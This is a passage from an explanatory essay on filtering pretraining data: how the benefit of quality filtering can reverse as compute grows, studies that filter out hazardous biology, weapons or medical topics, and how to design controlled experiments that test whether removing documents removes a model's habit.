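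One reason is that a filtered dataset runs out sooner. If a filter keeps 13% of the text, the model makes nearly eight passes over it in the time it would take to go through the full sample once, and it learns less from each repeat. Large models also seem able to learn from bad text without letting it interfere with the rest. Mohri and colleagues added documents with shuffled words, which still show which words occur together. This made the smallest model worse, but with enough training, every addition except the largest improved the 330-million-parameter model.

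For an attribution, this means that the effect of removing the same documents can change sign. As an invented example, suppose the loss is $3.6+1/c$ with filtered data and $3.3+2/c$ with all the data, where $c$ is the amount of compute. Filtering then changes the loss by

$$\Delta(c)=0.3-\frac1c$$

Removing the documents lowers the loss by 0.7 at $c=1$ and by 0.2 at $c=2$, but raises it by 0.2 at $c=10$. An attribution could be right about both smaller runs and still lead us to remove documents that help the largest run. A single small trial wouldn't reveal this, but two trials at different scales would at least show the benefit shrinking.

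*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had already reported such a reversal for models that match images with text. The strictest filter worked best with the smallest compute budget, and the loosest worked best with 20 times that compute.

Filtering probably still helps most developers. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their archive would beat using one standard filter only at around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current runs. This is a long extrapolation from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that, with suitable changes to training, up to ten passes over heavily filtered data can beat one pass over a dataset ten times larger. This result fits the same pattern if filtering stops helping only at higher compute than that paper tested.

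The reversal is also compatible with the good agreement that Khaddaj and colleagues found, because they gave larger models more data, while Mohri and colleagues trained repeatedly on a fixed set of text. The result does not cover every kind of bad data. Mohri and colleagues expect false statements in otherwise normal text to remain harmful, because a model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn the wrong capital.

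### Filtering by topic

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is one of the clearest cases of researchers testing a data change by pretraining new models. To keep a model from learning about a sensitive area of biology, they filtered documents by topic, using a list of keywords and in some cases a classifier, without computing influence scores. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. The models were otherwise identical, according to EleutherAI's shorter account of the work, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, so any difference between them beyond chance comes from the data.

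The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the removed topic. Their scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, so a general shortage of data can't explain the result. They still did worse than the unfiltered model after further training on 300 million tokens about the topic. But they could use the information when it appeared in the prompt, so filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to apply it.

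Filtering may have worked here but failed for most of OLMo's habits because knowledge comes from less of the training data than habits do. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small part of the data, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't require precise knowledge. Coalson and colleagues' result only partly fits this hypothesis, because ignoring 2% of the tokens nearly halved toxicity.

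Other studies of filtering by topic found weaker or less durable effects. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, compared pairs of models trained with and without documents about several kinds of weapons. Filtering lowered accuracy on questions about these subjects from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. That is a third of the possible drop, but the unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the test could hardly have shown a large effect. O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model reached about 50% on a similar test.

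Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier's accuracy at identifying documents did not reliably predict the effect of removing them. The classifier that did best on their synthetic test documents was used in a filter that slightly *raised* the trained model's score on the unwanted subjects. They suspect that real web pages differed too much from the test documents.

*DETER* (2026) used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for harmful knowledge. A filtered model with about a billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical articles to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested seemed far more resistant, but the studies differ in subject, model size and measure. A model may learn to predict the style of medical articles long before it can answer questions about their contents.

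More compute strengthened the effect of topic filtering, though it weakened the effect of quality filtering. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing whole documents left a model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one trained with 30 times less compute. Removing individual medical tokens raised this factor to over 7,000. The gap probably widens because extra compute helps an unfiltered model learn more medicine, while the filtered model has little medicine to learn from. Researchers studying quality filters, by contrast, measure performance on general text, which the removed documents could still have improved. A developer therefore can't apply the same correction for scale to every attribution.

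### Designing a decisive test

Suppose a developer believes that warm answers to practical questions teach a model to validate feelings, and wants to remove those answers from the training data for the next full run. A trial on smaller models could provide much of the evidence needed to decide if it meets these conditions.

The developer fixes the prediction in advance by writing down which documents they will remove, how they will measure the habit, and what result would count as success, such as a fall of at least one point on the grading scale from −5 to +5. This rules out trying many measures and reporting only the best. Matlin and colleagues also set limits on side effects in advance, such as a loss of at most half a percentage point on other benchmarks.

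A matched random control is a model trained without the same number of documents as attribution selected, chosen at random from those of similar length and subject. If this model and the one trained without the attributed documents lose the habit equally, the cause may be the smaller dataset or the missing subjects, and the result doesn't support the claim that the warm tone caused the habit. Training another model without documents chosen by a simple classifier tests whether attribution adds anything beyond the classifier.

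In **a positive control**, the developer plants data that causes a known habit, then checks that the method finds that data and that removing it removes the habit. Without this check, if removing data leaves a habit in place, the reason could be just that the method can't find causes or that the measure can't detect changes. The planted documents should be about as rare and varied as the documents behind the real habit are thought to be. For example, planted financial advice would be too easy to find if it made up half of the dataset.

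**Changes in both directions.** The developer removes the documents from the full dataset and also adds them to a narrow one, such as coding problems, after which the model shows little of the habit. Together, the two results distinguish cases that removal alone would confuse:

| Removing the documents | Adding them to narrow data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens the habit | Strengthens it | They teach the habit, and the remaining data doesn't fully replace them |
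| No effect | Strengthens it | They can teach the habit, but so can other documents |
| Weakens the habit | No effect | They help only in combination with other documents |
| No effect | No effect | They probably don't matter, provided the positive control worked |

Repeating each run with **several seeds**, which change the initial weights and the order of examples, helps guard against a lucky result. If the average grade varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 0.71, so a fall of one point could easily be chance. With three runs of each kind, the minimum Matlin and colleagues ask for, the standard error is 0.41.

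To check that a change isn't specific to the original test, a developer can use held-out questions that bring out the same habit in forms not used to compute the scores. The developer can also test the model on unrelated tasks to check for general damage, as happened in the OLMo run whose score for ethical frameworks fell only because its fine-tuning had gone wrong.

If the prediction fails, the explanation may be false, or the influence scores may be inaccurate. Matlin and colleagues suggest comparing the scores with the results of retraining a small model before rejecting the explanation. The reversal reported by Mohri and colleagues is another reason to run the trial at two or more scales, and to distrust a benefit that shrinks as the models grow.

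Such a test takes relatively little compute if small runs can predict the full run's results. It needs seven datasets: the full one, three versions with documents removed (by attribution, by the simple classifier and at random), the narrow one alone, and the narrow one with either the chosen or random documents added. With three seeds per dataset, the 21 runs would take 12% of the full run's compute if each used 1/175 of it, not counting the positive control and the second scale. But the evidence that small runs can predict results at 175 times the compute comes from losses on benchmark text, for a model far smaller than current ones. Nobody has yet shown the same for a habit like validating feelings.
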